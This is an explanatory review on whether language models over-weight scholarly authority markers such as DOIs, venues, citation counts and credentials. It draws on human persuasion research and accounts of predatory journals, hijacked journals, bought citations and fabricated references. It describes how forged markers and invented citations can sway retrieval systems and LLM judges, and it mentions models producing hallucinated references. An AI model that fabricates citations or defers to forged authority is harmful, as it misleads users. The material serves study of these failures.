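# Do Language Models Over-Trust Documents That Look Scholarly?

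## Markers of scholarly authority and what it means to over-trust them

Authority markers are signs of scholarly standing that a document can display whether or not its claims are true. A research article names its journal, its authors and their universities, and the earlier work it draws on. Most publishers also print a registered code, the digital object identifier or DOI, on the first page, and databases add a count of how many later papers cite the article. People now use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to read many documents of this kind, and researchers have begun to ask whether the models give these markers more weight than they deserve. Answering that requires some idea of what each marker certifies and a standard for how much weight it deserves.

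### What each marker certifies

An author who cites a document asserts that it exists and bears on the sentence, though possibly no one has checked either claim. A genuine reference is useful mainly because it gives the reader somewhere to look, but the cited document may make a weaker claim than the sentence does, or contradict it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that grade answers, gives an extreme example in which a citation to page 143 of an invented book on decimal comparison follows the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8.

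A DOI shows that a document has been registered. According to Crossref's *How do I spot a fake "DOI"?* (2025), the publisher sends the document's title, date, authors and web address to one of twelve registration agencies, a few of which specialise in films, music or construction materials. Anyone who then enters the DOI at the DOI Foundation's site reaches the document's current address. Crossref is the largest agency for scholarly work, with about 170 million records according to Open Pharma's *Scholarly records in Crossref*. Martin Eve of Crossref, quoted in infoDOCKET's *Crossref Asks, “What Do We Know About DOIs”* (2024), wrote that these range from peer-reviewed articles to scientific blog posts and that having a DOI is the only thing they share. April Ondis wrote on Crossref's blog in 2016 that a DOI is "a tool, not a badge of honor", and that its presence signals that the content's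 owner would like formal citations and thinks the content worth keeping permanently reachable. Crossref does examine publishers that apply for membership, but instead of reading their research it checks which titles they will register, whether another member has already registered them, and whether each item has a working page.

The name of a venue (the journal, conference or preprint server where a paper appears) shows that the paper passed that venue's own checks. Preprint servers usually do a light screening, while journals usually rely on peer review, in which a few specialists read the manuscript and advise an editor. Reviewers judge from the manuscript whether the methods and argument are sound. They seldom see the raw data and almost never repeat the experiment. Readers also can't tell from a venue's name how it checks papers, and predatory journals exploit this by charging authors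 a fee and claiming a review that they don't properly carry out.

Author credentials such as a degree or a university post are evidence of a person's training and employment. They are relevant to a particular claim only to the extent that the claim falls within that training. The h-index summarizes an author's publishing record as the largest number h such that the author has h papers with at least h citations each. For example, an author whose five papers have 50, 20, 9, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4.

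A paper's citation count measures how much attention it has received. It is the number of documents in some index that cite the paper, and a refutation adds to it just as an endorsement does. Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* that counts also rise with a paper's age. A journal's impact factor is an average, calculated by taking the citations in one year to what the journal published in the previous two and dividing by the number of articles. A few famous papers can raise that average substantially, so it is a poor guide to any single article. Ranking badges are even coarser, and they grade the venue rather than the paper. "Q1" puts a journal in the top quarter of its field on some citation measure, and "A*" is the top grade in CORE, a ranking of computer-science conferences.

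Academic style is the weakest marker of scholarly authority. It once took years to learn to write with an abstract, numbered sections and careful hedging, and the people who had learned tended to know their subject, but a language model can now produce the same style on request.

None of the markers in this list guarantees that a claim is true. They can still be useful evidence of truth, because a procedure that checks something else may let through more true claims than false ones.

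### Four points where a document can act on a model

An imaginary article reports that a herbal extract halves the length of a cold. The claim is false, but the article has forty references and a DOI, and it appears in a journal with a respectable name.

Scholarly markers can first affect a model during training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, and in doing so it stores many of the collection's claims. Developers may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of documents, such as medical papers. If the article is in either collection, the model may later recommend the extract without being shown any document. The user then never sees the markers, and any effect they had came during training, when they influenced how firmly the model learned the claim.

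Retrieval is the second point at which markers can matter. What a model stored in training goes out of date and is sometimes wrong, so many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents relevant to a question and places them in the model's prompt, the text it works from. A typical system cuts documents into passages, indexes them, and fetches those that best match the question. Markers can affect what is fetched if the search software, or a model choosing among the candidates, has access to them. Conversational search tools for academic papers commonly have this access, since they rank candidates on title, abstract and metadata without the full text, as Jinadu and colleagues note. In other systems, cutting documents into passages may remove most of the markers. A passage from the middle of the article keeps its in-text references but loses the journal's name, unless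 the system adds it back.

The model then reads the passage about the extract in its prompt. That passage may contradict another passage in the prompt that reports no effect, what the model learned in training, or both. Researchers call either disagreement a knowledge conflict. The model still has to produce an answer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) study what happens when the conflicting passages carry different source labels.

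Finally, over-trust can affect grading, where a language model acting as a judge (an LLM judge) scores an answer or picks the better of two. Suppose one chatbot recommends the extract and cites the article, while another correctly says, without a citation, that nothing much shortens a cold. A judge biased toward citations may rate the first answer higher. Ye and colleagues observe that developers also use judges' verdicts as rewards when they train models. This bias could therefore teach the next model to supply citations.

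Evidence about one of these points does not necessarily apply to the others. For example, a model might rank the article first among search results and still reject its claim after reading it.

### How much weight a marker deserves

There is an old view that an argument should stand on its own and that its source is beside the point. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, reply that the source is often a necessary part of a rational assessment: advice about a medical treatment should count for more from a doctor than from an anonymous blog. To say how much more, they turn to Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a marker, the rule is simplest in terms of odds:

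posterior odds = prior odds × P(marker | true) / P(marker | false)

The prior odds express the reader's belief in the claim before noticing the marker, and the posterior odds express it afterwards. A belief of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how common the marker is on documents whose claims are true divided by how common it is on documents whose claims are false. Hahn and colleagues describe this ratio as a natural measure of how informative a piece of evidence is. When it equals one, the marker should not change the reader's belief.

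Suppose that 30% of the documents on some topic make true claims, and that a certain marker appears on 60% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing the marker should move the odds that a document is true from 3:7 to 9:7, or from 30% to 56%. Now suppose that forgers copy the marker until it appears on 50% of the false documents. The ratio falls to 1.2, and seeing the marker should raise the probability only to 34%.

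| | True documents with the marker (of 300) | False documents with the marker (of 700) | Share of marked documents that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the forgery | 180 | 140 | 56% |
| After the forgery | 180 | 350 | 34% |

A reader who still arrives at 56% after forgers have begun faking the marker over-trusts it. Over-trusting a marker means letting it raise belief in a claim more than is justified by how well it actually separates true claims from false ones. A person's belief is a degree of confidence, and researchers usually treat a model's belief as the probability of an answer, which they read directly from the model's outputs or estimate by asking the same question many times.

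The reader in the example used the same habit before and after the forgery, and it became mistaken because the population of documents changed. Over-trust is therefore a relation between a reader and a body of literature, and a model that learned its habits from older documents could begin to over-trust as forgeries multiply. Ignoring markers altogether also leads to errors. Before the forgery, a reader who ignored the marker would have stayed at 30% belief when 56% was right, a larger error than the over-truster's later one. The forgery also raises the correct level of belief in an unmarked document from about 18% to about 26%.

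Markers also occur together, and a reader can't simply multiply their likelihood ratios. If a journal registers a DOI for everything it prints, a reader who already knows the journal learns nothing about the claim from the DOI. Treating the journal's name, the DOI and the impact factor as three pieces of evidence would count one fact about the venue three times. Similarly, a reader who has worked through a proof and found it sound learns little more from the name of the journal that printed it.

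*The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) helps explain what makes the ratio high or low. It gives a Bayesian account of arguments that rest on an expert's word, in which the strength of the argument depends mainly on the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. A venue name works a little like an indirect appeal to expert opinion, since it indicates that competent people reviewed and accepted the paper. It loses its force if the reviewers were incompetent, or if there were no reviewers and the journal lied.

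### Why a changed answer does not prove over-trust

The basic experiment in this field is to keep a document's content fixed and change only its markers. Jinadu and colleagues give a model ten papers and ask which one best addresses a research query. They then ask again with the same titles and abstracts but different metadata, for instance by swapping venues, citation counts, h-indices and affiliations between high-standing and low-standing papers. They measure the flip rate, which is the share of the model's choices that change. Because nothing else in the prompt is different, they treat a changed choice as evidence of bias "by construction". Ye and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models used as judges, and consider a judge biased if adding a made-up citation to an answer changes the verdict.

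Such a test isolates the marker as the cause, which no comparison of naturally occurring papers could do, because prestigious papers also tend to differ in content. But it establishes only that a reader is sensitive to the marker, not that the reader over-trusts it. Suppose the reader in the worked example must answer "true" or "false" and says "true" whenever belief passes 50%. Without the marker, belief is 30% and the reader says "false". Before the forgery, adding the marker rightly raises belief to 56% and changes the answer to "true". After the forgery, the marker should raise belief only to 34%, so the same change of answer would be a mistake. An experimenter who sees only the two answers records one flip in each case and cannot tell the justified change from the mistaken one.

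A model can also over-trust a marker without changing its answer, as when its belief rises from 30% to 48% but only 34% is warranted. Models usually select their words with some randomness, so a flip rate may include choices that would have changed on a second run of the identical prompt. A flip also need not favour the more prestigious paper. When Jinadu and colleagues swapped the metadata, fewer than half of the changed choices went to the paper with the higher authority score.

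Jinadu and colleagues defend the word "bias" without relying on Bayes' rule. The user asked for the paper that best addressed the query, but the model's choice depended on prestige, and the model did not disclose this. They say the same behaviour would not count as bias if the user had asked for highly cited work. This is a fair complaint about whether a model does what it was asked, but it leaves open whether venue and h-index help identify the sounder paper.

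To show over-trust, an experimenter needs some estimate of the likelihood ratio, and a few designs provide one. The cleanest design states the source's accuracy, which determines the ratio. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with four options and tells the model that a predictor, which favours one option, is right with probability r and otherwise picks evenly among the three wrong answers. If the favoured option is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If it is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − r)/3. The likelihood ratio is therefore 3r/(1 − r), which is 57 for a predictor that is right 95% of the time and exactly 1 for one that is right 25% of the time, the same as a blind guess. The model's shift can then be compared with the correct one. The two small models in this test moved towards the suggested answer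 even when the prompt put the predictor's accuracy at zero, which is over-trust by any definition. But a predictor with a stated accuracy is very different from a journal article. Models aren't given the corresponding figure for a DOI or a venue name, and estimating one would take a large sample of documents whose claims someone had checked independently.

Another approach makes the marker uninformative by design. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, present a benchmark that attaches real and fabricated citations to true and false claims in equal proportion. Within that benchmark, a citation is no evidence that a claim is true, so any extra belief it produces is unwarranted. One could object that the model had no way of knowing this, and that in ordinary text a claim with a citation is more often right. The objection has some force for claims the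 model cannot judge by itself, but none for the statement that 3.11 exceeds 3.8, which a competent judge can assess from its content alone. If adding a citation changes a model's answer to a question of that sort, the change comes closest to proving over-trust without any estimate of the ratio.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) test how models respond to real news sites that differ in reliability. They ask a model a question with a numerical answer, tell it that a particular site gives a different number, and ask again. The 132 sites have reliability scores that combine several independent rating schemes, and the selection balances reliable and unreliable sites at each level of popularity, to separate the effect of reliability from that of popularity. A model does well on their measure of "source discernment" if it revises its answers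 more for more reliable sites. Because the score depends only on the order of the revisions by size, a model that revised twice as far as it should for every site would get the same score as a perfectly calibrated one. Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, invent their newspapers and government agencies so that no model can have learned about them in training. This isolates the effect of source type very well, but the invented sources have no track record that could show whether the effect is too large.

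### The meanings of "authority bias"

Papers on these questions often use the phrase "authority bias", but not always with the same meaning. Jinadu and colleagues use it to mean sensitivity to academic metadata. Ye and colleagues define it as giving more credit to the statements of authority figures regardless of the evidence, and test it with invented book citations. Both uses concern authority markers on a document or an answer.

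In other studies, the authority is a speaker. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, vary the stated expertise of a person who endorses an answer and ask whether a misleading endorsement does more harm when it comes from someone more senior. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, have two copies of a model discuss which of two texts is better written, with one copy labeled "General Public" and the other "Judge", "Mentor" or "Expert". They count it as authority bias if the "General Public" copy comes to agree more with the other's opening position. They deliberately chose a task with no definite right answer to separate the label's influence from that of the truth, so their results cannot show how much agreement would have been too much. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) comes closer to defining over-trust. It describes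 "authority deference bias" as designated authorities' influence "beyond what their evidence alone would justify", and acknowledges that such labels help when the expert is right. This definition is still stricter than the Bayesian standard, under which an expert's standing can itself be evidence.

In *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) treat the user as the authority, which is the meaning of authority furthest from scholarly markers. They give a model two passages that agree on almost everything except the answer to a question. One passage is in the user's message and the other comes from a database, and they measure how much more often the model goes wrong when the user's passage is the false one. They link the effect to Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. They distinguish it from sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people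 what they want to hear, because the user here expresses no preference and only wants the right answer. The effect doesn't depend on either passage having a reference, a venue or a DOI, so a model could have this bias in full and still be indifferent to scholarly markers.

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, give experimental evidence for distinguishing deference to a source from deference to a user. They attributed the same wrong answer either to a "verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. In three of the models they examined, suppressing the internal signal associated with one kind of deference left much of the other in place. Training a model not to defer to its users may therefore do little to stop it from deferring to a document.

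## How citations and credentials affect human readers

Psychologists were studying deference to sources long before language models could be tested for it. Most readers can't repeat an experiment or follow a specialist proof, so they judge many claims partly by who makes them and where they appear. Experiments on this habit give some idea of how strong it is and when it disappears.

### Why readers use shortcuts

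Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, developed in the 1980s, still frames much of this research. According to the model, people weigh the arguments in a message when they have the motivation and ability to do so. When they lack either, they rely on cues such as the expertise of the source. In an experiment published in 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman told students that their university might introduce a compulsory final examination. Students who expected it to start the following year responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who expected it in ten years responded more to whether the arguments came from a high-school class or a national commission on higher education.

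Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model describes the cues as learned rules of thumb, such as "experts are usually right". People apply a rule when it makes them confident enough for their purpose. According to the model, people can also use a rule while reading carefully, and the rule may then affect how they interpret the text. Chaiken and Maheswaran showed this in 1994 with descriptions of a telephone answering machine. When the evidence in the description was mixed, even readers with a reason to read closely judged the machine more favourably if the description seemed to come from a respected consumer magazine rather than a discount store.

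Writing in 1999 about when people believe computers, B. J. Fogg and Hsiang Tseng distinguished four types of credibility. Presumed credibility comes from general assumptions about a kind of source, reputed credibility from what third parties report, surface credibility from a quick look, and experienced credibility from dealing with the source over time. Authority markers can supply all of these except experienced credibility. For instance, a ranking badge supplies reputed credibility, and academic style supplies surface credibility.

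Miriam Metzger and Andrew Flanagin listed the rules people use to judge what to trust online, drawing partly on focus groups. People trust names they recognise, sources that others endorse, and claims that several sites repeat or that match what they already think. They distrust sites that look amateurish or seem to be selling something. A high citation count resembles an endorsement, and a well-known journal has a name readers recognise. A false article in good academic style also avoids the amateurish look that might have made a reader suspicious.

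Schwarz, Newman and Leach (2017), in *making the truth stick & the myths fade*, list source credibility as one of several considerations in judging a claim, along with general acceptance, the amount of supporting evidence, fit with existing beliefs, and internal coherence. *'Would a Madman Have Been so Wise as This?'* (2017) argues that readers tend to accept highly plausible assertions from anyone, and that a credible source helps mainly with less plausible ones.

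### What a citation adds to a claim

The most direct human test of an authority marker is Putnam and Phelps's *The Citation Effect* (2017). In six experiments, people rated how likely true and false trivia claims were to be true, some with an in-text citation and some without. Citations raised belief by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation on average (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread). Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small and one of 0.5 medium. Repeating a claim seems to raise belief more. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* reports a meta-analysis, which pools earlier experiments, that put the effect of repetition at about 0.5. In *Reading is believing* (2011), repetition made statements seem more valid whether they came from a reliable or an unreliable source.

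Citations have also raised people's trust in a chatbot's answers. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked ten questions of their own on a website that returned short answers from ChatGPT. Depending on the group, answers came with zero, one or five citations. These were links, either search results for that answer or random links from other participants' questions. People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10, and gave higher ratings to answers with citations. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did.

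Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 checked at least one, but they did so for fewer than 10% of the answers that had any, even though checking only meant moving the mouse over a number to see a web address. Their average rating was 7.55 when they checked a random citation, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citation, a difference that could easily be chance. People who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it, so these ratings don't show that checking removed the unearned trust. The main statistical test also treats about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person supplied about ten of them, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

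Citation counts seem to matter more to students than the type of venue does. In *Starstruck by journal prestige and citation counts?*, Eika and Sandnes (2022) gave 145 technology students in Oslo pairs of contradictory findings with invented references. For example, one finding might be that a cancer treatment worked and the other that it did not. The two references in each pair differed in only one respect. The number of citations swayed the students most, followed by a recent date, and it made no difference whether the source was a journal or a conference. But when asked directly, the students said they relied on the type of venue about as much as on citations or date. People may therefore not judge sources the way they say they do, which is also a reason for caution about lists of criteria drawn from focus groups.

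The students in this design have only the reference to judge by. The results can rank the markers, but they can't show how much any of them would matter to someone who had read the papers.

### Scientists as sources

Credentials have produced larger effects than in-text citations. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) showed meaningless but impressive-sounding statements to 10,195 people in 24 countries. Each participant rated one statement attributed to a scientist, pictured with a chalkboard, and one attributed to a spiritual guru, pictured with stars. Participants rated the scientist's statement 0.70 points more credible on a seven-point scale, or about 0.4 standard deviations, and the scientist scored higher in every country. The gap was smaller among religious participants but did not reverse,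 although the researchers had expected the very religious to prefer the guru.

The comparison has no neutral source, so part of the gap may come from distrust of gurus. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* supports this with an experiment in which a reliable source raised belief in a claim and an unreliable one lowered it. Most people also did not endorse the nonsense. The median rating was the midpoint of the scale, which may mean "I can't tell". Participants spent slightly longer on the scientist's statement than on the guru's, so the scientist's authority does not seem to have made them read less.

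O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracín (2021), in *Misplaced trust*, tested whether scientific content makes people believe false claims more strongly, using claims they might meet outside a laboratory. In four preregistered experiments, each with 382 to 605 participants, Americans read an article claiming either that a government had created a (fictional) virus or that genetically modified food causes tumours. One version quoted scientists and described their studies, while the other quoted activists. Across the experiments, belief was 0.43 standard deviations higher among readers of the scientific version. This means that a randomly chosen reader of the scientific version would express stronger belief than a randomly chosen reader of the activist version about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if the versions had the same effect.

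On a belief scale from 1 to 5, the effect was 0.50 among people with high trust in science and close to zero among people with low trust. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that trust in science makes people vulnerable to pseudoscience, but their averages suggest a more qualified reading.

| Experiment | High trust, scientists quoted | High trust, activists quoted | Low trust, scientists quoted | Low trust, activists quoted |
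|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (virus) | 3.77 | 2.90 | 3.82 | 3.90 |
| 2 (virus) | 3.48 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| 3 (modified food) | 3.59 | 2.98 | 3.96 | 3.77 |

People who trusted science never believed the false article more than people who distrusted science did. They were much more sceptical when it quoted activists, but most of that difference disappeared when it quoted scientists. Some of the shift may have been reasonable, since scientists are a better source than activists on where a virus came from, and the participants couldn't have known that the studies were invented or discredited. The scientific version also described evidence, so the experiments can't isolate the effect of the credentials.

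In the fourth experiment, some participants first listed three cases in which people needed to think for themselves. They believed the article less than a control group did (3.23 against 3.54), whichever version they read. But every article in these experiments was false, so a reader who became more suspicious of everything would have looked like a better judge. It is unclear whether the exercise would also lower belief in true articles.

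### Irrelevant mathematics, graphs and brain images

Kimmo Eriksson's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012) tested whether a meaningless equation makes research seem better. He gave 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two real papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology, and asked them to rate the quality of the research. He added a sentence to one of the abstracts with an equation taken from an unrelated paper. That abstract tended to get the higher rating, but not from people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. The social scientists presumably knew more about the subject matter, so being able to evaluate the equation seems to have protected readers more than knowing the subject did.

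Other results of this kind have not replicated well. Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported in 2014 that adding a bar graph that only repeated the text made people more likely to believe in an imaginary drug. According to Discover's *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey*, the graph had more effect on people who said they believed strongly in science, much as O'Brien and colleagues later found for quoted scientists. But in 2018 Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen published four replications, with 623 participants in total, in which text with the graph was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. That same year, Cornell University found that Wansink had committed research misconduct, including misreporting data, so there is little reason to rely on the original result.

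Similarly, an early report held that pictures of brains made weak scientific arguments more convincing, but later replications found little or no effect. The evidence that irrelevant neuroscience in words persuades readers is somewhat stronger, though Hoogeveen and colleagues point out that it, like the nonsense equations, worked only on people without training in the field. The better-supported effects involve a source or a statement that readers can't assess, and the weakest involve decoration, so not everything that looks scientific is persuasive.

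### Checking a source by leaving the page

Readers have better ways to judge a document than by its markers. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. In one task, participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for American children's doctors. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it in 2002, after the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples.

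The fact-checkers all judged the Academy the more reliable source. Most of the students preferred the College, and several historians could not choose. Students and historians tended to stay on the page and examine its logo, domain name, layout and references, all of which the College could supply. Fact-checkers soon left the page and opened new browser tabs to find what others said about the organisation, a method that Wineburg and McGrew called "lateral reading". Historians are expert readers of documents, so their difficulty suggests that reading a page closely does little to protect readers when the page's owner controls everything on it.

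Lateral reading would have helped the participants in the pseudoscience experiments. The Journalist's Resource reports that they could not consult other sources, and that a good source checker would have discovered that a journal had withdrawn the study on modified food. However, in experiments published in *Nature* in 2023, Aslett and colleagues found that people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them, especially when the search returned low-quality sites. Part of the fact-checkers' skill was choosing which results to open.

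### What this predicts for models

If models use markers as people do, a marker should have a limited effect, roughly 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations in human terms. The effect should be strongest when the reader can't judge the content, and weak when the claim is obviously true or false. Extra markers should add little, just as a fourth citation adds little to a third. *You Understand, So I Understand* fits this last prediction. People believed a finding more when they heard that experts understood it, but the gain was larger for findings from a local newspaper than for those from an academic journal. The journal's name may have already suggested expert understanding.

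These predictions need to be tested because models differ from human readers in several ways. People use shortcuts partly to save effort, whereas a model processes every word in its prompt regardless of whether the question matters. A model may still be unable to judge a claim, but its gaps in knowledge differ from a person's. It might not need a marker in a field that most human readers don't understand, yet depend on one for a local fact that any resident could check. Models also learned from text in which citations usually accompany certain kinds of statement, and they could have picked up that association without anything like a belief about experts.

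Early comparisons of language models with people show both similarities and differences. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim can reverse a model's preference between sources, which resembles the effect of repetition on people. But academic titles, which make a person more credible to human readers, had only a weak effect on the 13 models they tested. Most of those models also slightly preferred women as sources, whereas earlier studies found that people trusted men more.

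Finally, an effect of 0.4 standard deviations in Hoogeveen's study is an average over participants who were impressed by the scientist and many who were not. Because people differ in this way, their errors partly cancel when they talk to one another or vote. A single model, by contrast, may answer the same question for millions of users, so a fabricated reference that changes its answer once may change it for most of them.

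## How predatory journals and fabricated references counterfeit the markers

How quickly forgery can make a marker worthless as evidence depends largely on how easily someone can produce it without doing the work it suggests. Most of the markers on a research article are easy to produce this way. Fabricating a reference with a language model now takes almost no effort and often happens by accident.

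### Registering a DOI

Crossref lets almost any organisation that produces scholarly or professional material register DOIs. According to its *ISR part two* (2022), staff check that an applicant seems able to meet its obligations, isn't barred by sanctions, hasn't been expelled before, and hasn't lied on the form, for instance about its location. They don't investigate its peer review. In one year Crossref admitted 2,322 new members and declined 39 applications, 34 of them from what was effectively a single organisation it had already expelled. Crossref argues that stricter rules would shut out new publishers before they could learn good practice, and that public records help others spot misconduct. Those are sensible reasons for a registry, but under this policy a DOI does very little to separate honest journals from predatory ones.

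Crossref expels members for misconduct, starting with the Indian publisher OMICS in 2019, but it keeps the records they created. In *Predatory publishers/journals*, a 2025 discussion that MTP began on Crossref's forum, a publisher asked about a suspected predatory operation with 18,210 DOI records. A Crossref employee replied that Crossref doesn't delete records because permanence is one of its basic principles. The employee added that it was considering a field to identify records from expelled members.

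### Journals that review almost nothing

*Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*, published in Science in 2013, is the best-known test of what a journal's acceptance means. The journalist John Bohannon wrote a paper claiming that a chemical from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells, and sent versions of it to 304 open-access journals that charge authors a fee. He invented the authors and their institutions, and he planted errors that a competent reviewer should have caught. He claimed that larger doses had larger effects, but his graph showed the same modest effect at every dose. The treated cells received alcohol along with the chemical, while the comparison cells did not, so the alcohol could explain the whole result.

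By the time Bohannon published, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. The others had abandoned their websites or were still considering it. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew any comment on the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those papers anyway. Journals from Elsevier, Sage and Wolters Kluwer were among those that accepted it. Bohannon had chosen the journals from two lists. Among publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on librarian Jeffrey Beall's blacklist of suspected predatory publishers accepted the paper, as did 45% of those in the Directory of Open Access Journals, a list of supposedly credible titles.

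These rates limit how much a reader can learn from a paper's acceptance by such a journal. Even if the journals accepted every sound paper they received, the likelihood ratio of acceptance would be at most 1/0.82, or about 1.2, for the publishers on Beall's list, and 1/0.45, or about 2.2, for those in the directory. A reader who gave a claim a 30% chance of being true should therefore raise that to no more than 34% for a journal from Beall's list and 49% for one from the directory. This assumes that Bohannon's paper is typical of unsound work. Its errors were deliberately obvious, and reviewers would presumably miss subtler ones more often, which would lower the ratios further.

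The biologist Björn Brembs objected that Bohannon had sent nothing to subscription journals, so his results can't show that open-access journals are worse. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting* (2013), Bohannon defended his choice of targets by saying he had tested every English-language publisher with a fee-charging open-access journal in a suitable field. That addresses the suspicion that he had picked bad publishers, but his study still lacks a comparison with subscription journals.

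The number of such journals has grown since then. Cabells (2026), a company that sells access to a list of predatory journals, counted 20,274 of them in January 2026, up from 15,000 in 2021 and 10,000 in 2019. The company had recently upgraded the technology behind its list, so part of the latest increase may reflect better detection.

Predatory journals also borrow the credentials of real people. Bohannon investigated the *American Journal of Polymer Science*, which described itself with passages reused from the website of a respected journal with a similar name and gave a street address that seemed to be the intersection of two highways. It still listed an Italian chemist as a reviewer more than a year after she had asked it to remove her name. Even an editor who agreed to the role may provide little oversight. The professor who headed one journal that accepted the lichen paper said he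 had left its operation entirely to staff for two years.

### Invented metrics and purchased citations

A journal can print a false impact factor. The US Federal Trade Commission took OMICS to court partly for advertising impact factors that the company had calculated itself. In 2019 a judge ordered OMICS to pay about $50 million for this and other deceptions, including false claims of peer review. Other companies, such as "Universal Impact Factor" and "Global Impact Factor", issue official-sounding scores to journals that the established indexes leave out. Beall kept a separate list of these companies, some of which charged for a score. Neither a person nor a language model can tell from the words "impact factor 6.2" who calculated the number.

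Citation counts take a little more effort to fake. In 2010 the French computer scientist Cyril Labbé invented an author called Ike Antkare and posted about a hundred computer-generated papers that cited one another. Google Scholar gave Antkare an h-index of 94. People can now buy citations. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of papers, can insert citations to a customer's earlier work. In 2024 researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi reported buying 50 citations for a fictional scientist for $300.

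At that price, a small journal could double its impact factor for about $600. If its 100 articles from the previous two years drew 100 citations, its impact factor is 1, and buying another 100 would raise it to 2. In practice this is harder, because Clarivate, which calculates impact factors, counts citations only from publications it has chosen to index. It also looks for anomalies. Research Professional News' *Taylor & Francis and Springer Nature among big names with journals suppressed* reports that Clarivate withheld impact factors from three journals in one year because of unusual citation activity, though Clarivate stressed that it was not accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

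### Hijacked journals

A fraudster can take an existing journal's reputation instead of inventing one. *Journal hijacking* (Abalkina, 2025) describes how hijackers copy a journal's title, serial number and other details, then charge authors to publish under its name. Some build a fake website, often for a journal that exists only in print. Others wait for a real journal's web address to expire and register it themselves, as happened to the *Russian Law Journal*. Its hijackers accepted hundreds of papers from various disciplines, and Web of Science, one of the two main selective citation databases, indexed them.

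Anyone who looks up a cloned journal's title finds the genuine journal's impact factor and quartile, so the clone appears to share its ranking. Some hijackers make up DOIs, which are easy to recognise when they start with 12, 16 or 20, because every real one starts with 10. Others register real DOIs. According to Retraction Watch's *New hijacking scam targets Elsevier, Springer Nature and other major publishers* (2024), a company called Springer Global Publications, which has no connection with Springer Nature, published dozens of papers on copies of major publishers' websites. It used its Crossref membership to register DOIs for papers in 13 cloned journals, and the DOIs led to pages that looked like the originals. The company said it did not "create, review, or manage the content" (Retraction Watch, 2024). Crossref suspended it and then, according to Crossref's list of expelled members,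 revoked its membership in February 2025. A reader who followed one of these DOIs would have found the cited paper, apparently in the cited journal, with only a slightly different web address to reveal the fraud.

Abalkina's public list of hijacked journals grew from just over 100 entries in May 2022 to more than 400 by the end of 2025. In an interview with Retraction Watch, she estimated that a hijacked journal whose articles reach Scopus, the other main selective database, could earn more than $1 million within several months. She also cited a study that found plagiarism in 66% of sampled papers from hijacked journals.

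In *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus* (2024), Abalkina identified at least 67 hijacked journals that had penetrated Scopus since 2013. Scopus had indexed unauthorised articles in 33 cases, its link to the journal's homepage was compromised in 23, and both problems occurred in 11. The Publication Plan's *Hijacked journals* (2024) compares this with the more than 27,000 active journals in Scopus, a share of about 0.25%. But even one hijacked journal can add many articles. Retraction Watch's *How hijacked journals keep fooling one of the world’s leading databases* (2021) describes one with nearly 3,200 articles from 2021 in Scopus by mid-May, when the journal had previously had fewer than 100 a year. Papers from hijacked journals also appeared in the World Health Organization's COVID-19 database, and Google Scholar indexes such journals.

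Sometimes a journal's name passes legally to a new owner who runs it differently. *Concerns regarding stealth journal transfers and DOI mismanagement*, a post on Crossref's forum, describes a journal that changed hands and then published articles that resembled paper mill output. DOIs for more than ten years of its earlier articles no longer worked.

### False references in reputable venues

Predatory and hijacked journals counterfeit the standing of a venue. Language models also fabricate references, which appear in good venues as well as bad ones. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, examine a typical example, an AI-generated reference to a nonexistent review of single-session mental-health treatments. The supposed first author has published on the subject, and the co-authors have worked with that author before. The volume and page numbers fit the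 journal and the year. The DOI doesn't resolve, but it begins like the journal's real ones.

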